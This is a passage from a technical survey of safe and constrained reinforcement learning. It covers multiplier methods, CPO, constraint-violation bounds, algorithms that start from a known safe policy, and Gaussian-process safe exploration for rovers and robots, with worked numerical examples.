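This works only if λ stays bounded, which is why the method needs a strictly safe policy to exist. With such a policy, λ never needs to exceed the reward the policy gives up divided by its margin. The slow route gives up 2 parcels compared with the coin toss and has a margin of 0.1, so the limit is again 20. The agent does not need to know the policy, but Efroni and colleagues' multiplier algorithms take this ratio as an input.

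*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early alternative to multipliers, called CPO. It was the first general-purpose method for neural-network policies that guarantees near-satisfaction of the limit at every update. CPO changes the policy only a little at a time, so that data from the old policy still predict the new policy's cost. Within this "trust region", it looks for the update that most improves the reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. CPO trained simulated walking robots and largely kept them within their limits, and newer methods such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still build on it.

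CPO's worst-case guarantee is weak, however. Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that provably never breaks the limit, but they expected its steps to be too small in practice, so CPO approximates it. The cost of a new policy can exceed the limit by up to √(2x) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)². Here x is the size of the trust region, γ is the factor that multiplies costs for each further step into the future, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action can cause in any state. With x = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the excess can reach 14. If each step costs at most 1, the worst possible total is 100. With ε = 0.1 the formula gives 140, which is more than that total, so the bound guarantees nothing.

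### What growth like √K means

Efroni and colleagues' planning algorithms solve the whole planning problem in each episode instead of using the multiplier. They plan with the most favourable costs and transitions that the data still allow. The plan always meets the limit under these estimates, so its true cost exceeds the limit by at most the estimation error. For an action tried n times, this error shrinks like 1/√n, and over K episodes the errors add up to order √K. Because the excess is bounded in every episode, the total bound doesn't rely on episodes below the limit to offset those above it.

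The bound is of order H²√(S³AK). For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, this is about 6.3 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the total could never exceed 10 million. After 100 million episodes the bound is 63 million, or an average excess of 0.63 per episode. The real excess may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

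The planning algorithms also need more computation to achieve their stronger bound. In every episode, the more accurate of the two solves a linear program with about S²AH unknowns, which comes to 4,000 in the small example and 40 million with 1,000 states. Practical systems therefore mostly use multipliers, even though multipliers give weaker guarantees.

Zhou and colleagues study environments with infinitely many states, where the agent must first learn which features of a state matter. To learn them, it has to mix random actions into its policies. The policies it computes can have a total violation with cancellation of order √K, but the best bound for the policies with random actions mixed in is of order K^(3/4). At a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^(3/4) is about 32,000. The larger bound is the relevant one for a real robot, which would carry out the random actions. Even that bound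 leaves out costs that the agent incurs on its way to the states it samples.

### Tightening the limit at first

A total that grows like √K has no ceiling. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, remove the growth by making the agent aim below the limit. Their algorithm OptPess-PrimalDual uses a multiplier, but in episode k it works with the limit τ − εₖ instead of τ. The margin εₖ shrinks as training goes on, approximately as

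εₖ ≈ 5H² × √(S³A × log(k/δ′) / k)

where δ′ is the failure probability δ divided by 16S²AH. Each episode in which the agent meets the tighter limit builds up slack, which offsets errors in other episodes.

The margins must offset the errors in the agent's cost estimates and the excess cost the algorithm has not yet corrected, which the final value of the multiplier measures. Over K episodes, the margins add up to about 10H²√(S³AK log(K/δ′)). The errors add up to at most 8H²√(S³AK log(K/δ′)), apart from terms that grow only logarithmically, and the final multiplier adds about 8H²√K. The margins therefore grow faster than these two quantities combined, and the total violation with cancellation stops growing. Regret still grows like √K, but its bound is larger than Efroni and colleagues' by a factor of about H divided by the margin of the strictly safe policy. The agent needs to know that policy's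 expected cost, but not the policy itself.

The rest of the bound comes from the early episodes, when the limit is tightened so much that no policy can meet it. The number of these episodes is of order H⁴S³A divided by the square of the strictly safe policy's margin. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 1, this is 10⁴ × 10³ × 4 = 4 × 10⁷, before constants and logarithms. The full formula with δ = 0.01 gives about 170 billion episodes. The bound on the total violation is the number of episodes multiplied by up to H. Halving the margin to 0.5 makes the early phase about four times as long.

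The bound on the total does not depend on K, but it is very large. In this example, εₖ starts at about 133,000 and is still about 178 after a million episodes, although no policy can cost more than 10. During this time the multiplier keeps growing and reward hardly affects the agent's choices. The agent follows its lowest cost estimates, which may lead it to states it has rarely visited, because the algorithm lowers these estimates to encourage exploration. Training a robot for a million episodes is not enough to reach the phase that the theorem describes.

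Another algorithm by Liu and colleagues estimates costs cautiously and starts from a known safe policy, so it can meet the limit in every episode. OptPess-PrimalDual has no such policy, and its only source of caution is the shrinking margin.

### Excesses that later episodes cannot offset

The multiplier methods so far bound only the total violation with cancellation, which hides the harm done by a robot that keeps alternating between its two routes. To stop this alternation, Müller and colleagues, and Kitamura and colleagues in a separate 2024 paper, add two terms to the objective. The first rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, and the second penalises large multipliers. In the two-route example, the reward for randomness makes the coin toss the single best policy at λ = 20, where previously both routes and any mix of them were equally good. With both terms, the policy and multiplier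 settle near one point instead of circling it.

Zuo and colleagues give the resulting bounds on the total violation without cancellation as order K^0.93 for Müller and colleagues' algorithm and K^(6/7) for Kitamura and colleagues'. At a million episodes, ignoring constants, these are about 380,000 and 139,000, compared with 1,000 for √K. The average excess per episode does go to zero, but slowly. Halving the bound on the average takes about 20,000 times as many episodes for Müller and colleagues' algorithm and 128 times as many for Kitamura and colleagues'.

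FlexDOME, Zuo and colleagues' algorithm with the nearly constant total, combines these two terms with a shrinking margin. The margin has to meet a stricter requirement than in OptPess-PrimalDual, because safe episodes can't offset violations in other episodes. Suppose the error in episode k is 1.6/√k in every second episode and zero in the others, while the margin is always 1/√k. Over 10,000 episodes, the margins add up to about 200 and the errors to about 160, so the total violation with cancellation is zero. But the error exceeds the margin by 0.6/√k in every second episode. Without cancellation, these excesses add up to about 60, and their sum keeps growing like √K with the number of episodes K.

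For a constant total without cancellation, the margin therefore has to be at least as large as the error in each single episode, apart from some early ones. Put simply, Zuo and colleagues prove two bounds for every later episode:

- excess cost ≤ max(0, error − margin)
- lost reward ≤ error + (H/ρ) × margin

Here ρ is the best margin of any policy, and the two error terms are of similar size. A larger margin reduces the first bound and increases the second.

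The size of the margin then depends on the error that shrinks most slowly. FlexDOME's optimisation error shrinks like k^(−1/3), but the error from estimating the environment and the bias from the two added terms shrink only like k^(−1/6). The margin must shrink no faster, so Zuo and colleagues set it to k^(−1/6) times a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, halving the margin takes 64 times as many episodes. The margin lowers the agent's reward in every episode, and the sum of k^(−1/6) over K episodes is about 1.2 × K^(5/6), which gives FlexDOME its regret of order K^(5/6).

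At a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000 and √K is 1,000, so the regret bound is 100 times larger. Part of the gap arises because FlexDOME's regret counts only shortfalls, which is a stricter measure than the usual regret. In return, after enough training, the final policy meets the limit by itself, so operators can deploy it without mixing it with earlier policies.

The constant is again a problem, because the bound on the early phase is of order H⁹ times the cube of another factor that depends on S, A and H. With 10 steps per episode, the bound is at least around a billion episodes unless that factor is below one. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random environments with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, and multiplied the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵ because it was too cautious. FlexDOME's total violation stayed nearly flat, while those of Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm and a plain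 multiplier method kept growing. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm. These results suggest that the design works, but they do not test the theorem, which requires a margin 100,000 times as large.

### Finding a safe policy first

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives another way to achieve a constant total violation without cancellation. Its algorithm, CV-OPS, spends the first episodes looking for a strictly safe policy, ignoring reward. One learner adjusts the policy to reduce cost. If there are several limits, a second learner identifies the one that the policies break most, so that the first can focus on it.

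The search ends when the slack collected so far is too large to be due to chance. If some policy has a margin of ρ, the slack grows roughly like ρt over t episodes, while the uncertainty grows only a little faster than √t. The slack therefore eventually exceeds the uncertainty, and does so sooner if ρ is large. The algorithm then takes a random mixture of all the policies it has run, which with high probability has a margin of at least ρ/2, and uses this mixture as its known safe policy. With high probability, it meets the limit in every later episode, so violations occur only during the search, whose length does not depend on K.

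CV-OPS has clear advantages over FlexDOME. Its regret grows like √K, it allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, and it estimates the safety margin, whereas FlexDOME needs a value for it in advance. But its regret measure lets good episodes offset bad ones, and in its second phase it has to solve an optimisation problem over all plausible environments in each episode. In a comparison by Zuo and Stradi, CV-OPS is the only algorithm that starts without a known margin and the only one with nonzero violation.

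Stradi and colleagues bound the length of the search by a constant divided by ρ⁴. With 10 steps per episode, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the bound is at least 49 billion episodes, even without the part of the constant that depends on the two learners. They note that a learner with a slightly better regret bound would reduce the fourth power to a square, which lowers this figure to about 220,000. Most of the 49 billion thus comes from a logarithm in the proof, and actual searches may end much sooner. The dependence on ρ is harder to avoid, because they also prove that any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √K must in some environments have a regret of at least order √K/ρ.

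### When no policy has any slack

All the bounded totals above require a strictly safe policy to exist, and the bounds become useless as its margin approaches zero. This excludes some natural limits. If operators allow no collisions, no policy can be strictly safe, because the expected number of collisions cannot be negative. The same happens when an emissions limit equals the lowest level the machine can reach.

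Total violation can still be limited to growth of about √K in these cases. Efroni and colleagues' planning algorithms assume only that some policy meets the limit exactly. Stradi and colleagues' SV-OPS algorithm achieves the same rate when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, even when safe episodes don't count as offsetting violations in others.

The newest work also allows the costs to change. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) presents one algorithm, WC-OPS, for both fixed cost distributions and changing costs. When the distribution is fixed, WC-OPS's regret and total violation without cancellation both grow like √K, even if no policy is strictly safe (so Slater's condition fails). An earlier algorithm for both situations guaranteed only K^(3/4) growth in that case, and its violation bound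 allowed cancellation.

WC-OPS estimates each cost by averaging past observations. If the violation grows beyond what chance would explain, the algorithm gives recent observations more weight so that its estimates follow changes in the costs. When costs change arbitrarily, the total violation with cancellation still grows like √K, but the algorithm guarantees a much smaller reward, only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward possible without any cost limit. Here ρ is now the margin that a policy keeps at every step, even in its worst state. A margin of 0.25 guarantees a fifth of the best reward, and with no margin the guarantee is zero.

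## Meeting the average-cost limit in every episode from a known safe policy

CV-OPS exceeds the limit in its first episodes because it has to find a strictly safe policy, but operators can often supply one. For example, a delivery robot can avoid collisions by staying on its charging dock, and Stradi and colleagues note that real applications commonly have such a "do-nothing" policy. For self-driving cars, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* suggests a rule-based controller that prioritizes collision avoidance and obeys strict speed limits.

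These policies earn little reward, but an agent that starts with one can stay within the average-cost limit throughout training. Liu and colleagues proved this in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, which also introduced OptPess-PrimalDual. Their agent starts with a strictly safe policy and an upper bound on that policy's cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most τ, and the agent's regret grows only like √K.

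Some knowledge of this kind is necessary. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can meet the limit in every episode with high probability and also keep its regret growing more slowly than K, even in problems with a single state. The agent must still explore, because if it ran only the known policy, it would stay safe but learn nothing about the states that policy never visits.

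### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent's estimates of reward and cost are uncertain, and the uncertainty shrinks as it collects data. A common way to explore is to treat each action optimistically, as if its reward were at the top of the plausible range. The agent then either earns that reward or learns that the estimate was too high and stops choosing the action. Assuming the lowest plausible cost would be unsafe, because the agent would discover its mistakes by breaking the limit. The algorithms in this section are therefore optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost, treating each action as if its cost were at the top of the plausible range.

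Suppose the robot's known route averages 0.02 collisions per run and the limit is 0.1. The robot has taken a shortcut 25 times without a collision. If the uncertainty after n runs is 1/√n, the shortcut could still average up to 0.2 collisions per run. Optimism makes the shortcut worth trying, but pessimism about collisions limits it to 44% of runs, since 0.44 × 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.02 is just under 0.1. After 100 collision-free shortcut runs, the uncertainty falls to 0.1, and the robot can take the shortcut every time.

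### OptPess-LP step by step

Liu and colleagues' algorithm for this setting, OptPess-LP, applies the idea to whole policies. In each episode it goes through five steps:

1. It counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state at each step of the episode. From the same records it estimates the transition probabilities, the average reward and the average cost.
2. It gives each state and action a confidence width β = √(Z/N), where N is the number of visits (or 1 if there are none) and Z = log(16S²AHK/δ).
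3. It raises each average cost by (1 + SH) × β. It also raises each average reward by a larger multiple of β, namely 1 + SH + 4H(1 + SH)/d, where d is the known policy's margin.
4. It uses the estimated transitions and the raised costs to compute the known policy's pessimistic cost. If this is at or above τ − d/2, the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit, the agent runs the known policy.
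5. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most τ and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. A linear program with about S × A × H unknowns finds it.

The fourth step tests a policy that the agent already knows is safe, to measure how good the data are. As long as the data cannot confirm that this policy is safe, they are too poor to show that any other policy is. Waiting until the estimate falls below the midpoint also leaves slack of at least d/2, which the agent can use to try other things.

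The limit holds because the algorithm raises its cost estimates enough to cover two kinds of error. An action's observed average cost may be too low by up to β. The estimated probability of each of the S possible next states may also be off by up to β, and landing in the wrong state changes the remaining cost by at most H, so these errors add up to at most SHβ. The total is at most (1 + SH)β, which is the amount the algorithm adds. The pessimistic cost is therefore at least the true cost for every policy simultaneously, including those the agent has never run.

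The proof that the agent also learns first bounds the number of episodes, n, in which the fourth step makes the agent run the known policy. In each of them, the pessimistic cost exceeds the true cost by at least d/2, so the overestimates add up to at least n × d/2. But each run also adds data about the states the policy visits, which limits the sum to order √n. Both bounds can hold only if n is at most of order H⁴S³A/d², for margins up to 1.

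After this phase, the best safe policy may still fail the test because its pessimistic cost is too high. A mixture that runs it in some episodes and the known policy in the others will pass if the share is small enough. Liu and colleagues show that the share can be at least d/(d + 2x), where x is the amount by which the test overestimates the best policy's cost. With d = 4 and x = 8, it is 20%. The reward bonus in the third step is large enough to make even this mixture look at least as good as the best safe policy really is. The policy the agent chooses looks at least as good as the mixture, so it can fall short of the best safe policy only by the amount that the agent overestimates its reward. These errors shrink with experience and give a regret of order

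H³√(S³AK)/d + H⁵S³A/d²

up to logarithmic factors, again for margins up to 1.

The constants are large. One example has 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, a limit of 5, a known policy that costs 4, δ = 0.01 and a billion episodes. Even in the easiest case, where the known policy passes through the same ten states every time, its pessimistic cost takes about 150 million episodes to fall below 4.5. After that, a single untried action still has a pessimistic cost of about 600, although no episode can cost more than 10. The remaining slack of 0.5 therefore lets the agent try such an action in only about one episode in 1,200.

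### Diluting a risky policy with a safe one

OptPess-LP rules out any policy that fails its test. S-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, instead mixes such a policy with the known one until the mixture passes. It first picks a new policy from a generous set, which contains every policy that would be within the limit if costs were at the low end of their plausible range. This set includes the best safe policy with high probability, but it can include unsafe ones too. S-OPS then computes a pessimistic cost w for the policy it has picked, using the highest plausible cost of each action and the highest plausible chance of reaching it. It caps w at H, since no episode can cost more. If w is at most τ, the agent runs the new policy. If not, it runs the known policy, whose cost is c₀, with probability

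λ = (w − τ) / (w − c₀)

and the new one otherwise.

Suppose the limit is 10, the known policy's cost is 6 and the pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost is 14. Then λ = (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5, and the mixture's cost is at most 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 14 = 10. If the new policy's true cost is 12, the mixture's cost is 9. When more data lower the estimate to 11, λ falls to (11 − 10)/(11 − 6) = 0.2, and the mixture's cost is at most 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 11 = 10. Once the estimate is 10 or less, the agent no longer needs the known policy. If there are several limits, S-OPS computes λ for each one and uses the largest.

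Because the estimate is capped at H, the agent gathers data on new policies from the first episode. With 20 steps per episode, the estimate is at most 20, so λ is at most (20 − 10)/(20 − 6), or about 71%, and the new policy runs at least about 29% of the time. In the ten-step example above, S-OPS would run a new policy in at least one episode in six, whereas OptPess-LP runs only the known policy for 150 million episodes.

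The limit holds for the expected cost averaged over the coin toss. The agent tosses once, before the first step, and follows the chosen policy for the whole episode, so in half of the episodes in the example it runs a policy whose expected cost may be as high as 14. An operator who judged each episode by the policy that actually ran could therefore still find violations. Müller and colleagues object to mixtures of past policies for a similar reason, but the problem is milder here because each episode's own mixture meets the limit.

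Stradi and colleagues' regret bound grows like √K but with a factor of 1/d² for margins below 1, even when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. Zuo and Stradi reduce the factor to 1/d without changing the algorithm. They rearrange the mixing rule to

λ × d = (1 − λ) × (w − τ)

which gives 0.5 × 4 = 0.5 × 4 in the first case above and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1 in the second. On the left is the probability of running the known policy, which determines how much reward the agent gives up. On the right is the new policy's estimated excess, weighted by how often the new policy runs. The agent also learns about the new policy in proportion to how often it runs, and this keeps the sum of the right-hand side over training to order √K. The earlier proof ignored the weight. Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin, without leaving the limit, and then uses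 it as the known policy.

### Less pessimism for the same safety

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP, which Liu and colleagues had published without experiments. They found it so pessimistic about costs that it kept choosing the known safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds optimism about the environment model. OptPess-LP evaluates every policy in a single estimated model, whereas DOPE considers all models that fit the data and chooses the policy and model together to get the best predicted performance. This allows more policies to meet the estimated cost limit. The true environment may be worse than the chosen model, but DOPE's cost penalties are large enough to cover the difference.

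DOPE also estimates transitions more precisely. If an action has led to the same next state every time, the uncertainty about where it leads shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N. In the example where the known policy always takes the same path, DOPE's test would pass after about 230,000 episodes instead of 150 million. But the algorithm as Bura and colleagues define it runs the known policy for on the order of H⁴S²A/d² episodes, a number fixed in advance for the worst case.

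They compared the algorithms on small problems and averaged the results over 20 runs. In one problem, a device buffers up to 20 packets of video and chooses between a fast and a slow service at each of ten steps, using the fast one at most five times on average. The known policy used a fifth of the permitted cost. DOPE and OptPess-LP both kept every policy within the limit. DOPE's regret began to level off during the test, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. OptCMDP, one of Efroni and colleagues' planning algorithms, learned fastest but broke the limit repeatedly. Starting DOPE from a less cautious known policy reduced its regret slightly.

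Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, found a small error in DOPE's proof. The proof requires that the cost penalty never rise as data come in, but the penalty depends on an estimated variance, so it can rise. They fix this with a larger penalty that does not depend on the variance. This restores the guarantee but loses most of the advantage in predictable environments, where the number of episodes in the example rises from 230,000 to tens of millions.

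Their own algorithm, DOPE+, uses variance differently. An error about the next state matters only if the possible next states differ in their remaining cost. DOPE allows for a difference of H at every step. But the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance, which is the sum of the contributions from each step, is at most H². Over H steps, that averages to at most H per step, or a typical difference of about √H. DOPE+ can therefore multiply the transition uncertainty by 8√H where the repaired DOPE uses 2H.

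The table compares the main regret terms for 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a margin of 1 and a billion episodes. It leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with K. The maximum reward per episode is 10. Zuo and Stradi count a state separately for each step of the episode, so their bound has S × H in place of S before conversion.

| Algorithm | Main regret term | Average loss per episode |
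|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/d | 2.0 |
| DOPE | H³√(S²AK)/d | 0.63 |
| S-OPS, as analysed by Zuo and Stradi | H³√(S²AK)/d | 0.63 |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 × √(S²AK)/d | 0.20 |

The figure for DOPE+ is misleading at this scale. The new multiplier, 8√H, is smaller than 2H only when episodes have more than 16 steps, so it is larger here. The penalty also includes a term of 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. In this example, an action would need about 100 billion visits before that term fell below 1, the highest cost a step can have. DOPE+ does improve the result for long episodes and extremely long training, where its regret comes within a factor of √S of the smallest possible if the margin is proportional to H.

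These algorithms all keep separate records for every state and action, which is impossible for a large language model. Chen and colleagues keep every executed policy within its limits by restricting the size of each update. Each update can use at most half of the current model's slack, as cautiously estimated. A barrier term in the objective also pushes the model away from the limits when its slack gets small. Every policy, including the perturbed copies of the model, then keeps some minimum slack throughout training. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − Tδ over T updates, so a 99% guarantee over 10,000 updates needs a δ of one in a million.

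### Several objectives at once

Operators may want a robot that delivers quickly and also saves its battery. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) extends the mixing rule of S-OPS to such cases. The operators give each objective a weight, and the algorithm, CSTRL, looks for a safe policy that keeps the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable values small. These values are unknown because they depend on which policies are safe. To learn them, the agent runs one additional policy for each objective in every episode, and also mixes each of these with the known safe policy. A variant explores once without weights and can then compute a safe policy for whatever weights the operators choose later.

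Like S-OPS, the basic algorithm needs a strictly safe policy and its costs. If the agent knows the policy but not its costs, it can run the policy until the estimated slack is at least three times the uncertainty, then continue with a cautious estimate. With 20 steps per episode, a margin of 4, one limit, a million episodes and δ = 0.01, this initial phase takes at most about 4,000 episodes. It causes no average-cost violations because the policy is safe.

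If the agent does not know a safe policy either, it has to search for one in an estimation phase like that of CV-OPS, and the policies it runs there may break the limit. The "zero constraint violation" in the paper's title applies only when the agent has a safe policy from the start.

The paper also covers limits on single steps, which again apply to an average, the expected cost at a given step.

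### What an average limit can do about a single run

All these guarantees share the main weakness of an average limit, which is that it allows some episodes to go very badly. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, so under a limit of 25 it would qualify as the known safe policy for OptPess-LP or S-OPS, with a margin of 15.

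One response is to limit something other than the average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions risk measures such as conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share of episodes. In the example, the worst tenth averages 100, so a limit of 25 on that figure would rule the policy out. But the linear programs in OptPess-LP and DOPE do not carry over directly, because they depend on expected cost being a weighted sum of the probabilities of visiting each state, and the average over the worst episodes is not such a sum. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead turns the remaining budget into a threshold for each action. With six units left and twelve steps to go, for example, an even split would allow 0.5 per step.

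Defenders of the average limit can reply that operators choose what counts as a cost. *Safety Modulation* (2025) sets the cost to 1 when a safety violation occurs and treats the limit as the tolerance for violations. If a failure also ends the episode, the expected cost equals the probability of failure, and a limit of 0.001 means at most one failure in 1,000 runs on average. The algorithms need no changes. The policy that costs 100 in every tenth episode would count as failing 10% of the time, far over the limit.

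This reply is sound, but low limits make learning slow. Costs cannot be negative, so the known policy's margin d is at most the limit, here 0.001. The main regret terms grow with 1/d, and the time OptPess-LP spends on the known policy grows with 1/d². In the earlier example, cutting the margin from 1 to 0.001 increases the number of episodes from 150 million to 150 trillion.

Operators also need evidence that the known policy is good enough. To be 95% confident that it fails in at most one run in 2,000, which would give a margin of 0.0005, they need about 6,000 runs without a failure.

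## Staying in safe states by expanding outwards from a known safe region

An average limit of one failure in 1,000 runs still permits failures, and some machines cannot recover from even one. A planetary rover that drives into a crater it can't climb out of, for example, has no later episodes. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore applies the safety condition to every step. Each state has a safety value, such as how far its slope is below the steepest the rover can climb, and the agent must never enter a state whose value is below a threshold. The agent does not know these values in advance and has to learn them from noisy measurements.

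The methods in this section keep the agent out of a state until the data show that it is safe, unlike SUCBVI, the algorithm by Xiong and colleagues, which treats a state as safe until the data show otherwise. For these methods to make progress, the agent must start in a region it knows to be safe, called the safe seed, and nearby states must have similar safety values.

### How one measurement certifies its neighbours

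Suppose the delivery robot has to learn its way around an uneven yard, where it tips over if the ground is too steep. The safety value is how many degrees the slope is below the tipping limit, so the threshold is 0. The operators know that this value changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. Several measurements show with high confidence that the value where the robot stands is at least 1.0 degree. The value x metres away is then at least 1.0 − 2x, so every cell within 0.5 m is safe.

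The robot can now drive to a cell inside that circle and measure again. If the lower bound there is 1.6, everything within 0.8 m of the new position is safe too, and the region grows. If the lower bound is close to 0, the region stops growing in that direction. In general, the agent certifies a state s′ if it has already certified some state s for which

lower bound at s − L × (distance from s to s′) ≥ threshold

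L is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the safety value can change with distance. It is 2 per metre in the yard.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this rule in an algorithm called SafeOpt. The work was motivated by problems such as spinal cord therapy, where a doctor chooses among many patterns of electrical stimulation and some of them hurt. SafeOpt gets its lower bounds from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Given some measurements, the process gives a mean and a standard deviation for every option, including untried ones. The standard deviation is small near a measurement and large far away. For example, if it is 1 everywhere at first and the process assumes a length scale of 2 m, one exact measurement cuts it to 0.47 at a distance of 1 m but only to 0.99 at 4 m.

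The confidence interval for each option is the mean plus or minus √β standard deviations, where β sets how cautious the agent is. SafeOpt keeps only the overlap of all intervals so far, so the bounds never loosen. In each round it considers the certified options that might be the best and those that might help certify new ones, and tries whichever has the widest interval. A simpler version that always tried the most promising certified option sometimes got stuck, because it never tested the mediocre options at the edge of the region that would have let it certify better ones.

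Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and gets close to the best option it could safely reach. They also tested it on data recorded from 351 stimulations in 126 configurations in rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable configurations, while a standard algorithm without a safety rule soon chose an unsafe one. In a second test, on film ratings, SafeOpt very occasionally recommended a film that scored below the threshold.

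### Getting there and getting back

SafeOpt can try any certified option next, whatever it tried before, but a robot has to drive from one place to another. It can't safely reach a safe cell if every route crosses unsafe ground, and entering one is dangerous if it can't get back out. For example, a crater's floor may be flat and safe while its walls are too steep to climb.

SafeMDP, the algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, adds both requirements. It assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, and repeats five operations:

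1. It certifies states with the neighbour rule.
2. It keeps those that the agent can reach in one step from the current region and from which it can get back to that region through certified states only.
3. Among these, it looks for expanders, which are states where the most favourable plausible measurement would certify something new.
4. It sends the agent to the expander with the widest interval, by the shortest safe path, and takes a measurement.
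5. It stops when there are no expanders left, or when none has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and certifies as safe everything that any method could certify from the same start with measurements of accuracy ε.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill in one corner and a crater in another. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the limit at 25° for caution. Within 525 iterations, the simulated rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. Without the return requirement, it soon got stuck in a state with no safe path onward. With the return requirement but no safety values, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action. Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small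 part of the area.

The theorem does not cover this test. Its formula for β gives more than 200,000 after 100 measurements when δ is 0.01, even if the term for how much the agent can learn from the measurements is only 1. Turchetta and colleagues used β = 2 throughout, because the cautious value would have left the rover little room to explore. They explain that this aims at safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. The test shows that the method can work with much narrower intervals, but the theorem's safety probability does not apply to the rover's run without violations.

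### Adding reward

SafeMDP maps the safe region and ignores reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) extends it to an agent that also has to learn where the reward is. The algorithm, SNO-MDP, maintains two sets of states. The agent moves only within the pessimistic safe set, which contains the states that it has certified as safe using lower confidence bounds and that meet the reach and return requirements. The optimistic safe set uses upper bounds instead, so it contains every state that might still be safe. The agent uses it to judge where further measurements could be worthwhile.

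In its basic form, SNO-MDP first expands the pessimistic set until the safety measurements are accurate enough. It then stops exploring for safety and tries to maximize reward inside the set, with the same kind of optimism about reward as OptPess-LP. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods can handle this second phase because the set's boundary is now fixed.

Mapping the whole safe region wastes time if the reward is close by. Wachi and Sui add an early-stopping test in which the agent plans as though it could enter every state in the optimistic set, assuming the highest plausible rewards outside the certified region and the lowest plausible rewards inside it. If the best plan still stays inside, the agent ends the safety phase. They prove that stopping early preserves both the safety guarantee and the near-optimal reward. A more practical variant weights each uncertain state by the probability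 that it is safe, which keeps the proof of safety but loses the one for reward.

On a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain, the basic version earned 49% of the reward of an agent that knew all the rewards and safety values from the start. Early stopping raised this to 78%, and the practical variant earned 81%. SafeMDP, which does not optimize for reward, earned 34%. None of these agents took an unsafe action.

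### CoLSafe-MDP: the same idea with a cheaper estimate

The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about 1,000 times as long. This is a problem for a rover with a small onboard computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the structure of SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. The resulting algorithm is called CoLSafe-MDP.

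In the version they tested, the estimate for a cell is the plain average of all measurements taken within a distance b, called the bandwidth. With N such measurements, the true safety value lies within the following distance of the estimate:

L × b + σ × (√(N + 1) / N) × √(2 log(2S√(N + 1) / δ))

The first term accounts for measurements taken up to b away, which can differ from the cell's value by up to L × b. The second accounts for measurement noise, where σ is the noise level and S is the number of states. The bound holds simultaneously for all states and times with probability at least 1 − δ, and the same formula bounds the error in the reward estimates.

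Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08 per cell, b = 1 cell, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05 on a grid of 400 cells. With these values, the error bound is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below 0.08, however many measurements the agent takes.

Updating the average takes the same time after 10,000 measurements as after ten. For each cell, the algorithm stores the weighted sum of the measurements, the sum of the weights and the sum of the squared weights. A new measurement changes these totals only for cells within the bandwidth, which here are the agent's own cell and its four neighbours. The agent still has to recompute the safe sets and plan its routes, and that work depends on the size of the grid.

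Training has two phases. In the safety phase, the agent looks for certified cells from which a single action leads to an uncertified cell that might be safe, and drives to the one with the widest interval. If there are none, it drives to the certified cell with the widest interval. The phase ends when the error bound is at most a chosen value e in every certified cell. In the reward phase, the agent plans only within the certified region, assumes the highest plausible reward for each cell and keeps updating its estimates as it moves.

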